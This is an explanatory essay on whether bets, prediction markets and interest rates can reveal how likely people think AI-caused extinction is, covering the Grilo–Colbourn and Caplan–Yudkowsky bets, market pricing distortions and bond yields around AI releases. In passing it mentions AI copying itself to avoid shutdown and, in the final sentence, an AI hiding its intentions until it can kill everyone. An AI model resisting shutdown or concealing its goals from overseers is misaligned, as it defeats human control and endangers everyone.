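The best-known bet on AI extinction, between Yudkowsky and Caplan, is poor evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was. He warned in the comments that the bet did not necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". In 2016 he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, on a Go match between a human and an AI and on the American presidential election, while Caplan kept winning his bets. Yudkowsky joked that he would use Caplan's luck to save the world, and asked for the announcement to mention this.

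Grilo and Colbourn's bet is simpler and a hundred times larger. Grilo paid the €10,000 directly to PauseAI, a campaign group Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 plus inflation in January 2028, either to Grilo or to an organisation he chooses. Grilo planned to choose The Humane League, an animal charity. Most of his past donations had gone to work on existential risk, but he had become sceptical about it, and *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* explains that he wanted to raise more money for animals.

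Caplan offered Colbourn the same two-for-one repayment as Yudkowsky, but over less than four years instead of thirteen. Caplan called this a much better deal for himself, but said pessimists should think the opposite, because AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected.

### What does the optimist have to believe?

Suppose the optimist pays *L* at the start and the pessimist promises to repay *R*, measured after inflation, in *T* years. Let *p* be the chance of extinction before then, and *d* the chance that the pessimist defaults if humanity survives. The optimist is repaid only if humanity survives and the pessimist doesn't default, so the expected repayment is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*R*.

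The optimist also gives up whatever *L* would have earned elsewhere. At a real return of *r* a year, it would have grown to *L*(1 + *r*)^*T*. The bet is worth accepting if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*R* > *L*(1 + *r*)^*T*.

Grilo keeps his savings in a global share fund and assumed a real return of 5% a year, the average for world shares from 1900 to 2022. Over the 3.67 years until Colbourn's payment, €10,000 would grow to about €12,000. Since Colbourn owes €20,000, Grilo needed at least a 60% chance of being repaid for the bet to match the fund.

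Grilo's acceptance therefore shows only that he put the combined chance of extinction or default below 40%, not that he believed his own forecast of 1 in 10 million a year. He expected to receive about 90% of the possible benefit. If we treat that as a 10% chance of default, he would have broken even with a one in three chance of extinction, about 900,000 times his forecast for the period. His forecast lowers the expected repayment by less than one cent.

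The longer the bet, the more the optimist's decision depends on the return available elsewhere, which is assumed to be 5% for every optimist in the table.

| Bet | Years | Real yearly return if the pessimist pays | Chance of repayment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | 13 | 5.5% | 94% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | 3.67 | 21% | 60% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | Under 4 | At least 19% | 61% or less |

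On this assumption, Caplan's 2017 bet was much riskier than the later ones, because he could expect to break even only if the combined chance of doom and default was no more than about 6%. If he could have earned only 2% a year, he would have needed just a 65% chance of repayment to break even. Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. One of his readers, Ted Sanders, thought the most important question was whether both men or their estates would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

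Bets on other terms could in principle test lower probabilities. An optimist who considers extinction practically impossible should accept a repayment only slightly above what the money would have grown to elsewhere. But we could show that Grilo puts the risk below 1% only if we knew his expected return to within about 0.3 percentage points a year and his estimate of the chance of default to within about one percentage point, and nobody knows either that precisely.

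Short deadlines don't solve this problem. A return of 5% a year adds about 0.4% over the four weeks from 4 December 2026 to 1 January 2027, the same compensation an optimist would need for a 1 in 270 chance of extinction. The difference between a risk of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million would be worth about ten cents on a $1,000 bet, so a bank fee or a small doubt about the pessimist's honesty would matter more.

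### Is it just a loan?

The economist Scott Sumner pointed out in the comments on Caplan's 2017 post that the end of the world would cancel his mortgage too. He thought the bet was just a loan, though he accepted that it made sense as a way for two well-known people to put their predictions on record.

The bet is an expensive loan to Colbourn's side, which received €10,000 and owes twice as much, adjusted for inflation, 3.67 years later. The real interest rate is 2^(1/3.67) − 1, or about 21% a year.

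Zach Stein-Perlman argued in the comments on Grilo's post that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 elsewhere, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 in four years. Neither the bet nor an ordinary loan gets repaid if humanity goes extinct. If the chance of extinction is *p*, the expected repayment is (1 − *p*) × €15,000 for the loan and (1 − *p*) × €20,000 for the bet, even before adding inflation to the bet. At *p* = 90%, those are €1,500 and €2,000. The loan is cheaper unless extinction is certain, so a pessimist who can get one has no financial reason to take the bet.

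This assumes that the borrower makes a single payment at the end. Many ordinary loans require monthly payments, and a pessimist would make some of those before the world ended. In a prepaid bet, the pessimist pays nothing until the deadline, which benefits someone who expects to die before then. But if the bet and the loan have very different interest rates, this advantage would matter only to someone close to certain that the world will end.

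The objection also affects what we can learn from the optimist. The break-even formula assumes that Grilo would still have the €12,000 from his shares if he refused the bet. In fact, shares would be as worthless as Colbourn's promise if everyone died. If Grilo would otherwise have kept the money invested until 2028, the chance of survival multiplies both sides of the formula and cancels out:

(1 − *d*)*R* > *L*(1 + *r*)^*T*.

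His acceptance would then show that he put the chance of default below 40%, but not how likely he thought extinction was. The risk of extinction should affect his decision only if he would otherwise have used the money sooner, for example by giving it to an animal charity in 2024.

### Why did Colbourn accept?

Colbourn gave several reasons against borrowing in the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. He couldn't get a bank loan because he had no stable income. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. Stein-Perlman also suggested borrowing to invest, which would free other money for PauseAI. Colbourn answered that a 50% fall in the market could force him to sell.

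The lack of a bank loan only partly answers the loan objection. Even at 15% a year, a €10,000 loan grows to about €16,700 in 3.67 years, less than Colbourn will owe Grilo. Colbourn was paying extra to avoid putting up security.

He also thought that money was worth far more to PauseAI in 2024 than twice the amount would be in 2028, because it might help to prevent a catastrophe. This explains why someone would borrow at a high rate for a cause, but it is equally a reason to take a cheaper loan. Grilo suggested that a person in this position should borrow from banks until further loans become as expensive as the bet, and then do both. On that view, being able to get a cheaper loan is not a reason to refuse the bet.

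Colbourn's main reason was publicity, which a private loan would not have attracted. He said he wanted to back his view with money, and that the bet would be worthwhile if it persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. He had offered to bet up to $250,000, and to sell a rental house if necessary to pay what he owed. He would have preferred an opponent who dismissed AI risk altogether, but Grilo was closer to a friend, since both men belonged to the effective altruism community.

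One commenter objected that if people accept terms that lose them money because the publicity helps their cause, others can no longer treat bets as evidence of what they believe. Colbourn denied that he expected to lose money. He said there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, and he expected his investments to more than double by the deadline if humanity survived.

With a 50% chance of extinction before repayment, Colbourn would break even on average, because he received €10,000 up front and would have a 50% chance of repaying €20,000. Grilo noted that Colbourn's median date for extinction was slightly after January 2028, so Colbourn should have expected a small loss. If we spread his 50% risk of extinction evenly over five years, he had about a 40% chance of not living to repay, and the expected repayment was about €12,000.

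Colbourn's hopes for his investments make his side of the bet even harder to interpret. An investor who expects to more than double their money in under four years, after inflation, should be happy to borrow on these terms even if they think extinction is impossible. Colbourn's arguments and campaigning show that he was clearly worried about AI, but the financial terms add little evidence of this.

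Many more people wanted to bet on survival than on extinction. Several of Grilo's readers offered to bet against Colbourn on the same terms, one of them for a six-figure sum. Caplan wrote that nobody had tried to take Yudkowsky's side against him until Colbourn did. This imbalance could mean few people expect extinction so soon, but a 21% real return would attract plenty of lenders anyway. Stein-Perlman argued that in an open market, competition between lenders would push the price of the bet towards that of a four-year personal loan. The price would then depend on how reliable the borrowers were, and would be weak evidence about the probability of extinction.

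### Will the pessimist pay?

An optimist needs a pessimist who sincerely expects doom but will still keep enough money to pay if it doesn't come. A reader called Sasha pointed out to Colbourn that someone who is nearly sure humanity will die within four years has little reason to protect their reputation beyond that. If they think the money could help prevent the disaster, they even have a moral reason to spend it all. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post similarly thought that Yudkowsky's chance of defaulting might depend on how strongly he believed in AI risk.

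So an optimist should assume a higher chance of default when the pessimist's forecast is more extreme. An optimist in Grilo's position can tolerate a 40% chance of default, but in Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky, even a 6% chance would turn the expected profit into a loss if Caplan could earn a 5% return elsewhere.

Colbourn replied that he put the chance of doom at about 60%, and that he wouldn't break his word even if it were above 90%. In his view, people who harm everyone else for short-term gain are the reason AI is so dangerous. He said he valued his public reputation more than the sums he was betting. Grilo also considered whether Colbourn might keep the money to fight AI risk, but thought the world would look about as dangerous in 2028 as it did in 2024, so Colbourn would have no new reason to default.

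Collateral would protect an optimist who can't rely on trust, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If Colbourn had €20,000 to lock in an account as a guarantee while he raised €10,000 for PauseAI, he could have given PauseAI €10,000 of it without betting and kept the rest. Yudkowsky made this argument in the discussion of Colbourn's offer, and at least one reader who had been considering such bets agreed.

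A house is better collateral because its owner can still use it or rent it out. Colbourn had considered this but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such a contract. Independent escrow requires both sides to trust the third party holding the money. Contracts that run automatically on a cryptocurrency network would need collateral worth far more than the bet, in case the currency's value collapsed.

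bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, describes an arrangement with Colbourn that replaces the bet with a promise to make a gift. bruce gave $5,000 to PauseAI US. In return, Colbourn promised $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, both adjusted for inflation, to bruce or a charity of bruce's choice. Each payment is due only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time.

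The total repayment is 1.5 times the donation instead of double, but part of it is due sooner, so the real return is again about 21% a year. Because the repayment is split, the donor also finds out before 2028 whether Colbourn will pay anything. Doubts about enforceability were discouraging other people, so bruce published a template, but warned that its wording did not guarantee that a court would enforce it.

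Because of the deed's one-billion threshold, a disaster that killed 88% of the 8.2 billion people alive would cancel the debt, although humanity would be far from extinct. Caplan's bets still require payment if any biological humans are living on the Earth's surface. In practice he would probably struggle to collect $500 from the survivors of such a disaster, so whether he gets paid also depends on more than whether humanity goes extinct.

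### Why don't pessimists borrow more?

Caplan used his 2026 bet to challenge other pessimists. He had never met one who claimed to be "massively borrowing" to enjoy their final years, though he thought anyone who took such a forecast seriously would obviously do so. One of his readers also wondered why pessimists weren't betting him much larger sums.

A pessimist can answer that the debt will still be due if the world survives. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what someone with a loan due in 2033 plans to do if everyone is still alive then. If they mean to repay it, they have to start preparing now, so the loan gives them little extra to spend. He also points out that most people can borrow only a limited amount on good terms, and may need it more later. He makes an exception for mortgages, which let people borrow a lot at low rates.

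Uncertain timing makes heavy borrowing even riskier. According to Mowshowitz, Yudkowsky thinks that AGI could come very soon, seems inevitable by 2050 unless civilisation collapses, and would almost certainly kill everyone. Even someone who believes all of that could easily be alive and in debt when a ten-year loan comes due.

To see how much a worried person should change their spending, suppose someone has $1 million to live on for 40 years, earns no interest, and gets the same benefit from each doubling of their yearly spending. Without any danger, they should spend $25,000 a year. If they learn that the world has a probability *p* of ending in exactly five years, their best plan is to spend 1/(1 − *p*) times as much in each year before that date as in each year after it. With *p* = 50%, that means about $44,000 a year for five years and, if the world survives, $22,000 a year from then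 on.

This is a noticeable change, but its total benefit only equals that of spending about 4% more every year. For a 10% chance of doom, yearly spending should be just 11% higher before the danger than after it. Interest on borrowed money shrinks these differences further. Under the terms of Colbourn's bets, each dollar now costs two dollars later, so someone with an even chance of survival has no reason to shift any spending to before the danger.

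Caplan's challenge is much stronger against someone who is nearly certain of doom. At a 99% chance of doom in five years, the person in the example should spend more than 90% of their money before then. *You can't really bet on doom*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeats a story from the psychologist Paul Bloom about a computer science professor who told an audience there was a 99% chance that AI would make humanity extinct in about ten years. When Bloom asked whether he was saving for retirement or his children's education, the professor avoided the question. If he was saving as usual, either he didn't believe his number or he hadn't thought about what it meant for his life.

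Even then, ordinary behaviour is weak evidence of insincerity. The essay mentions research showing that people who learn they have a fatal illness mostly go on spending as before, apart from medical costs and moderate changes in donations and investments. Nobody would conclude that they don't believe their doctors. The essay's main explanation is that society offers a clear plan for a normal future and none for the end of the world, and that people who try to persuade politicians about AI would lose credibility if they spent their entire pensions on parties.

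Mowshowitz adds that living as though there were no tomorrow stops being fun after a few weeks or months. The people most worried about AI may also prefer to spend extra money trying to prevent the disaster, as Colbourn did with Grilo's €10,000.

Some pessimists have acted on their forecasts. Mowshowitz recalls that RAND Corporation employees who worked on nuclear strategy during the Cold War didn't pay into their retirement accounts, because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. This is good evidence that they were sincere, but not that they had judged the risk correctly.

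### Payments before the end

Researchers can learn what people believe about the end of the world without asking them to repay anything. In *The economics of faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2016) offered prizes of varying sizes to members of a religious group that expected the world to end on 21 May 2011, payable either before or after that date. A believer certain of this should prefer even a tiny prize before the date to a very large one after it. Someone who put the chance of the end at 90% and cared only about expected money should choose $15 before the date over $100 after it.

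This design removes the risk that the pessimist will default. It also makes the loan objection less important, because hardly anyone borrows at rates that would make $15 now as good as $100 a few weeks later. But it works best for people who are confident of a particular date, and few AI forecasters are. It can't measure tiny probabilities any better than a prepaid bet can, because ordinary impatience affects how much money people will accept now more than a tiny chance of extinction does.

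Pessimists can also ask for something other than money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*, proposed paying people who expected slower AI progress than he did for a two-hour discussion of their reasons. He also proposed paying them to promise that, if they later came round to his view, they would publicly admit he had been right and give him a platform. Under these proposals, the pessimist pays first and would receive the help while it could still be useful.

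Another kind of bet separates the danger of AI from its timing. A commenter on Caplan's 2017 post said he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky would owe him $1,000 plus inflation if someone created an unaligned superintelligent AI and the world survived. If nobody builds such an AI, Yudkowsky keeps the $10, so an optimist who expects AI to be harmless but slow to arrive could still lose. The loan objection still applies to this bet, but unlike an ordinary borrower, Yudkowsky owes money only if those conditions are met.

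*You can't really bet on doom* recommends ordinary bets on earlier events, which both sides would live to settle. One suitable question, from the adversarial collaboration, is whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If the concerned participant staked $100 against the sceptic's $900, then by their own estimates the concerned participant would expect to gain $150 and the sceptic $90. They would still have to agree on who judges the result, and winning would show better judgement about what AI can do, not about whether it will kill everyone.

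## What can market prices say about extinction?

A prediction market lets people trade shares in an event. On Polymarket, one of the largest, a "yes" share pays $1 if the event happens and a "no" share pays $1 if it doesn't. If one trader buys "yes" for 20 cents and another buys "no" for 80 cents, the platform holds their combined $1 until the deadline. People usually read the price of "yes" as a probability, here 20%, because anyone who thought the event much more likely could expect to profit by buying "yes".

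This reasoning fails for extinction. The LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* points out that nobody can win by betting that humanity will be wiped out, so traders have an incentive to bet "no". A trader who cares only about the payout should pay nothing for a "yes" share, whether they think the risk is 30% or one in a billion. Users of the prediction market Manifold found one exception. Manifold's question about extinction before 2030 counts only biological humans, so if everyone had been uploaded to computers by then, "yes" would win and the uploads could collect the winnings.

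Sites that award points instead of money have the same problem as the XPT's prizes for 2030. A forecast of zero gets the best score if humanity survives, and nobody is left to deduct points if it doesn't.

One Manifold user found a possible sign of this on Metaculus, where forecasters compete for points. The user multiplied the site's forecasts for five steps: weak AGI by the start of 2027 (50%), superintelligence within three more years (48%), a bad transition (50%), the death of at least 95% of humanity in an AI catastrophe (75%), and extinction after a loss that large (40%). The product is 3.6% for this decade alone, while the site's direct forecast of extinction by 2100 was 1.4%. The five questions don't fit together exactly, so the mismatch doesn't prove that people skewed their answers. But forecasters can at least earn points for being right about the first two steps.

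### Why an impossible event can trade at 4%

A second force pushes the price of "yes" up. Anyone who buys "no" has to leave their money with the platform until the deadline, when they could have earned interest elsewhere. If safe investments pay a yearly rate *r*, a "no" share that is certain to pay $1 in *T* years is worth only 1/(1 + *r*)^*T* today. The price of "yes" can therefore stay as high as

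1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*T*

before anyone has a reason to bet against it. The table shows this limit at 4% interest for an event that everyone considers impossible, starting from 4 December 2026.

| Deadline | Highest "yes" price that attracts no bets against it |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 0.3% |
| End of 2027 | 4.1% |
| 1 January 2030 | 11.4% |
| End of 2100 | 94.5% |

The limit for 1 January 2030 is above 10%, more than a thousand times the 0.01% chance of extinction by 2030 that the XPT superforecasters estimated. A market price of 5% or 10% would therefore not show that traders disagreed with them.

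For most events, a real risk would raise the limit further, because buyers of "no" would want compensation for the chance of losing. They wouldn't want compensation for the risk of extinction, because the Treasury bill they could have bought instead would be just as worthless if everyone died. The same reasoning applied in the objection that a prepaid bet is only a loan. The probability of extinction can therefore affect the price only by changing the interest rate.

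### Betting on the return of Jesus Christ

Polymarket has run this experiment with a different event, the return of Jesus Christ in 2025. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year* (2025), another LessWrong post, reports that within three days traders had wagered more than $100,000 and the price of "yes" had settled at 3%. A sceptic could have made over $13,000 by pushing the price down to 1%, but only by locking up more than $1 million until the end of the year. Bloomberg's *Bet Against Christ's Return Pays 5.5% Annual Gain on Polymarket* (2026) reports that people bet about $3.3 million on the question over the year.

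The next market, on Christ's return before 2027, was much busier. Parry (2026) reports in *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* that traders had exchanged more than $70 million by December, and that "yes" had cost between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year. Parry notes that a Treasury bill paid about 4% a year with far less risk than a cryptocurrency betting platform.

Interest explains why few people bet against a 3% price, but not why anyone pays 3 cents for "yes". Some buyers may be joking or devout. The LessWrong post's main explanation is that buyers plan to sell before the deadline, when holders of "no" will pay extra to get their cash back for other bets. This worked in the 2024 American election. In late October, "yes" shares in Kamala Harris winning safe Republican states such as Kentucky cost about 0.3 cents. On election day they reached 1.5 cents because traders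 needed money for other bets, even though her chances hadn't improved. Anyone who bought early and sold that day got back five times their money.

Some people had motives for trading that were even less related to the event. A reader of the post explained that Polymarket pays daily rewards to people who keep offers open, and that at very low prices it requires offers on both sides. Someone can therefore bid for "yes" without believing the event will happen. In February 2026 the price rose from under 2% to about 4%. Parry cites a Gizmodo report that attributed the rise to a second market, on whether the first would go above 5%. People who had bet that it would had a reason to spend money pushing the first market's price up.

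A platform can remove the interest problem by paying interest on the money it holds, as the American exchange Kalshi began to do in 2024. A commenter on the LessWrong post proposed investing traders' stakes in Treasury bills, and Manifold has tried lending people money against their positions. Removing the interest problem should bring the price close to the true probability for a question about Jesus. An extinction market would still have the first distortion, so the price of "yes" should drop towards zero however great the danger was.

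### Manifold's prices as opinion polls

Manifold's users mostly trade in a play currency called mana, so the desire for profit affects its extinction prices less. A commenter on a LessWrong post by Kendiukhov that listed several markets on AI doom called them "mana-weighted polls", because traders can't benefit if the answer turns out to be "yes". Users buy to register an opinion, and the opinions of those who spend more mana count for more.

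The prices are also inconsistent with each other. A user pointed out that Manifold's market on extinction from any cause before 2030 was priced lower than its market on AI wiping out humanity by then, although the first event includes the second. In an ordinary market, traders would buy the underpriced "yes" shares until the inconsistency disappeared. But a "yes" share on extinction will probably never pay out, so nobody profits from correcting the price.

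Markets on smaller disasters have had few traders. On 16 March 2025, Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* stood at 5% with seven traders. On 7 February 2026, Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* stood at 3% for at least a million deaths before 2030, with eight traders. The first price is higher, although the event requires about 400 times as many deaths. The second question also counts only actions that the AI's operators couldn't reasonably have predicted, but with so few traders, one person can set the price.

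### Could a better market fix this?

Several prediction-market users prefer markets on smaller disasters because people would survive to collect their winnings. One commented on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* that such markets should replace the "tired" ones about AI wiping out humanity. An analyst could draw a curve through the prices for a million, ten million and a hundred million deaths, then extend it to estimate the chance that everyone dies.

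The result would depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve, as it did with war deaths. Suppose the 3% chance of a million deaths is right. If the chance falls with the square root of the death toll, the chance of 8.2 billion deaths is about 1 in 3,000. If it falls in proportion to the death toll, it is about 1 in 270,000. If an AI able to kill a million people would go on to kill everyone, it is close to 3%. Yudkowsky takes something like the last view. He commented on the 5% market that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. Traders who agree with him should ignore those cases when they set a price, since they couldn't collect their winnings if everyone died. The price would then leave out most of the danger.

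Another fix is to base the payout on a later judgement instead of the outcome. The creator of a Manifold market promises to ask experts in 2100 what probability people in 2023 should have given to AI causing extinction, or something worse, before 2075. If the market pays according to their answer, holders of "yes" can profit even if humanity survives. This resembles reciprocal scoring, except that the experts who decide the payout live decades later. One user objected that hindsight bias would be enormous, because everyone answering the poll would know that humanity had survived. Another replied that people have estimated the danger of the Cuban Missile Crisis without that problem.

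The price would be too low even if the experts were unbiased. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 50% or practically zero, so the right estimate today is 25%, and the experts later find out which it was. The risk was 50% in only a third of the worlds that survive, so the average payout across all surviving worlds is about 17 cents. A trader should pay no more than that, and less after allowing for seven decades of lost interest.

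The economist Robin Hanson has proposed trading tickets to refuges built to survive a catastrophe, because the tickets would be useful during the catastrophe itself. If each ticket were valid for a particular period, a jump in the price of 2027 tickets relative to 2028 tickets would suggest that buyers had become more worried about 2027. The price would also depend on how well people expected the refuge to work and how much they would pay to live in one. A ticket is worth buying only for a disaster that the refuge would survive, so ticket prices could give useful warnings about pandemics or nuclear war but would reveal little about an AI that hunted down survivors, or any other event that killed everyone.

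Kendiukhov created markets on questions other than whether the catastrophe happens. In one, traders bet on whether Yudkowsky will claim to be more than 50% sure that AI will kill everyone within a year. Either side can collect if it wins, but a correct price would show only how likely Yudkowsky was to make that claim.

### What interest rates can show

People stake trillions of dollars in the markets that set interest rates, rather than a few hundred mana. The relevant rate is the real one, after inflation. Suppose someone would normally lend $100 today for $102 in a year. If they learn of a 1% chance that everyone will be dead by then, they have only a 99% chance of being able to use the money, so they now want about $103. If everyone reasons this way, people save less and the real rate rises by about one percentage point.

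Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set this out with a standard formula from economics, the Ramsey rule. With the hazard rate of extinction *h* written separately, it is

*r* = *ρ* + *g*/*σ* + *h*.

Here *ρ* measures ordinary impatience, *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another. Growth raises the real interest rate because people who expect to be richer later have less reason to save now. With *ρ* at 1%, *σ* at 1 and growth of 1%, the rate is 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%. Extinction risk adds to the rate one for one, so a 1% chance of extinction every four weeks would add about 13 percentage points.

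The next table shows the increase that some of the forecasts from earlier sections would imply if everyone believed them and the risk were constant over the period.

| Forecast of extinction | Addition to the real rate, in percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Grilo: 1 in 10 million a year | 0.00001 |
| XPT superforecasters: 0.01% by the end of 2030 | 0.001 |
| Hinton: 10% to 20% within 30 years | 0.35 to 0.74 |
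| Invented forecaster who expects dangerous AI soon: 1 in 12 by 1 January 2030 | 2.8 |
| Colbourn: 50% within five years | 14 |

Interest rates could therefore show whether investors shared Colbourn's view, but not whether they agreed with Grilo or the superforecasters, because nobody can measure the other parts of the formula to a thousandth of a percentage point.

Chow and colleagues found that extinction risk raises the real interest rate in every main type of model they examined, while expected growth doesn't always do so. If people care only about how much they have compared with others, for example, a boom that enriches everyone doesn't change how much they save, but the prospect of extinction still does. Using inflation-linked bonds and surveys from 89 countries, they also found that real rates are higher where people expect faster growth. This new market evidence is about growth,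 so their claim about extinction rests mostly on theory.

Actual interest rates have been far too low to fit the most alarming forecasts. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives real rates on 10 May 2023 of 1.2% over one year and 1.6% over thirty, and calls the one-year rate "utterly at odds" with AGI arriving within twenty years. Chow and colleagues first made their argument in an online post that year, concluding that either advanced AI was a long way off or investors were badly underestimating it. The puzzle remained in March 2026, when Halperin discussed on a Mercatus Center podcast why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't yet visible in interest rates (*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026). By August, according to Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), US Federal Reserve policymakers were also debating how AI would affect interest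 rates.

Parry gives an interest rate of 4% before inflation for Treasury bills in December 2026. Even if none of that made up for inflation or impatience, it would imply at most about a 0.3% chance of extinction in four weeks. But this is weak evidence about the chance of extinction before 1 January 2027, because central banks largely control such short-term rates. Chow and colleagues use long-term rates for a similar reason.

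### Bond prices and new AI models

If investors worry about AI, news about it should move bond yields (the returns bonds offer at their current prices). *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. For comparison, it repeated the analysis with thousands of sets of random dates. Around the real releases, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks.

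The fall was statistically significant only for the 17 releases around which Metaculus forecasters moved their expected date for AGI earlier. Faster AI progress came with lower interest rates, although both explosive growth and a greater fear of extinction should have raised them. The pattern held when Andrews and Farboodi left out any single release, but it became statistically insignificant when they left out certain sets of two or three.

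In the simplest model, the average release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. An extreme outcome is one that makes money worthless, through extinction or through such abundance that nobody needs it. The second explanation is hard to believe on its own. If 30 releases each took 0.098 points off the yearly risk, it would have fallen by almost 3 points in three years, so investors must have either thought the risk was at least that high to begin with or kept finding new reasons to worry between releases.

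Andrews and Farboodi also tested this reading. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are both worthless if everyone is dead by then. A change in the chance of extinction should therefore change both prices by the same proportion and leave their ratio unchanged. But the ratio for long-term bonds changed, so something else, perhaps expected inflation, must have changed too.

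Several other explanations have nothing to do with extinction:

- AI may enrich people who own shares and leave the buyers of safe bonds expecting to be poorer.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save most of their income, which would increase demand for bonds.
- Faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, co-authors of *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, have developed this idea.

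The effect in the first explanation can be large. In a model by Caleb Maresca, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate still falls to near zero. If Maresca is right, rates could also stay low despite a real fear of extinction, because a three-point fall from inequality could offset a three-point rise from that fear.

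*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), a follow-up to the paper's first version, makes the pattern harder to explain. It separated open models, which anyone can download, from closed models, which companies keep to themselves. As Andrews and Farboodi describe its results, yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones. Greater fear of misuse could explain the rise, but so could an expectation that open models would spread the gains from growth more widely.

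### Who would move the price?

Markets correct mistakes when better-informed investors can profit from them. Few investors seem to expect extinction soon, and those who do can't move rates much. Suppose bond prices reflected investors' average estimate of extinction risk, weighted by wealth. If investors with 1% of all wealth saw a 10% yearly risk and everyone else saw none, the real rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, about as much as real rates fell around a typical AI release.

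A worried investor with plenty of money would also struggle to profit. They could borrow bonds, sell them and hope to buy them back at a lower price. If the real yield on a bond that makes a single payment in ten years rose from 2% to 3%, its price would fall by about 9%, and the investor would keep the difference. But they would profit only if other investors became frightened while there was still time to spend the money. If no one else came to expect extinction, the investor would lose money on the trade even if they were right.

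Chow and colleagues note that bond yields can reflect the danger even if ordinary savers don't foresee it, as long as investors in financial markets do. Professional investors would probably notice a danger that built up over several years, with growing disasters and alarmed governments, and their selling could raise long-term yields well before extinction. But they would have no reason to sell if an AI concealed its intentions until it was ready to kill everyone.
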